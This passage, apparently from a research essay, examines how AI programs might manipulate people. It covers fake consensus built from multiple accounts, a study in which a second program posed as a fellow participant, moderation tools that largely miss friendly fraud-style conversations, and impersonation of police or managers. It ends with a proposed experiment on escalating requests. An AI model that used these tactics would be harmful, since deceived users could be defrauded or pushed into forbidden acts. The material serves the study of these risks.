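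A program's ability to use many names is more distinctive. It can make the next request from another account, or surround someone with what appear to be people who have already agreed. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested whether people would follow this kind of apparent agreement. Participants discussed a subject with a persuading program, either one-on-one or with a second program that played a fellow listener. In some versions the second program came to share the persuader's view, and in one it did not. In some it had also made friendly small talk with the participant beforehand.

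Inventing other participants could backfire, since Gorassini and Olson found that people rated themselves as less helpful when told that everybody was doing the same favour. Invented participants would also lack the influence that real friends had on the Mississippi volunteers. Accounts that Ruth has never met can make an act look normal, but she will not have to face them in person.

Reach matters most, as the earlier arithmetic for a million people suggests, but two obstacles limit it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms use identity checks to restrict access to their users, and that it is hard to get people to have conversations as long as those in their study without paying them. A program that sends a million first messages may therefore get very few second replies.

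Filters offer less protection than those obstacles. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 imitation friendships of the kind fraudsters cultivate and checked them with three moderation tools. One tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two flagged 2% or less, and every flag they inspected was a false alarm set off by an innocent remark. One of the tools caught 97.6% of imitation tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. A friendly conversation gives a filter nothing to find until the request itself arrives. (The tests used imitation conversations because the researchers could not send real victims' messages to outside companies.)

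### Presence and recognised authority

A text-only program cannot meet the conditions that mattered most when people did serious harm. Obedience in Milgram's procedure dropped sharply when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone or when people could stop without a confrontation. With text messages, the sender is absent and the reader can stop without a confrontation. A text-only program also lacks the body and university backing that the robot with the shock generator had.

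A program can fake authority more easily than presence. It can claim to be a policeman, a licensing officer or Ruth's own manager, and the hoax calls to restaurants show that such a claim is sometimes enough to make people obey. But the caller in Kentucky stayed on the line for hours, whereas a message gives Ruth time to ring the real person before she acts.

No experiment so far has had a machine ask people for a series of growing favours that ends in a costly or forbidden act. Such a study could stay within ethical limits by borrowing from the cheating experiments. A model could work with participants on paid tasks for several weeks, ask some of them for small departures from the rules and others for none, and then ask all of them to report a false score worth a few pounds. With 200 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 32% in the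 share who report the false score. Including people who refused the small requests in the analysis would matter more than the choice of model.
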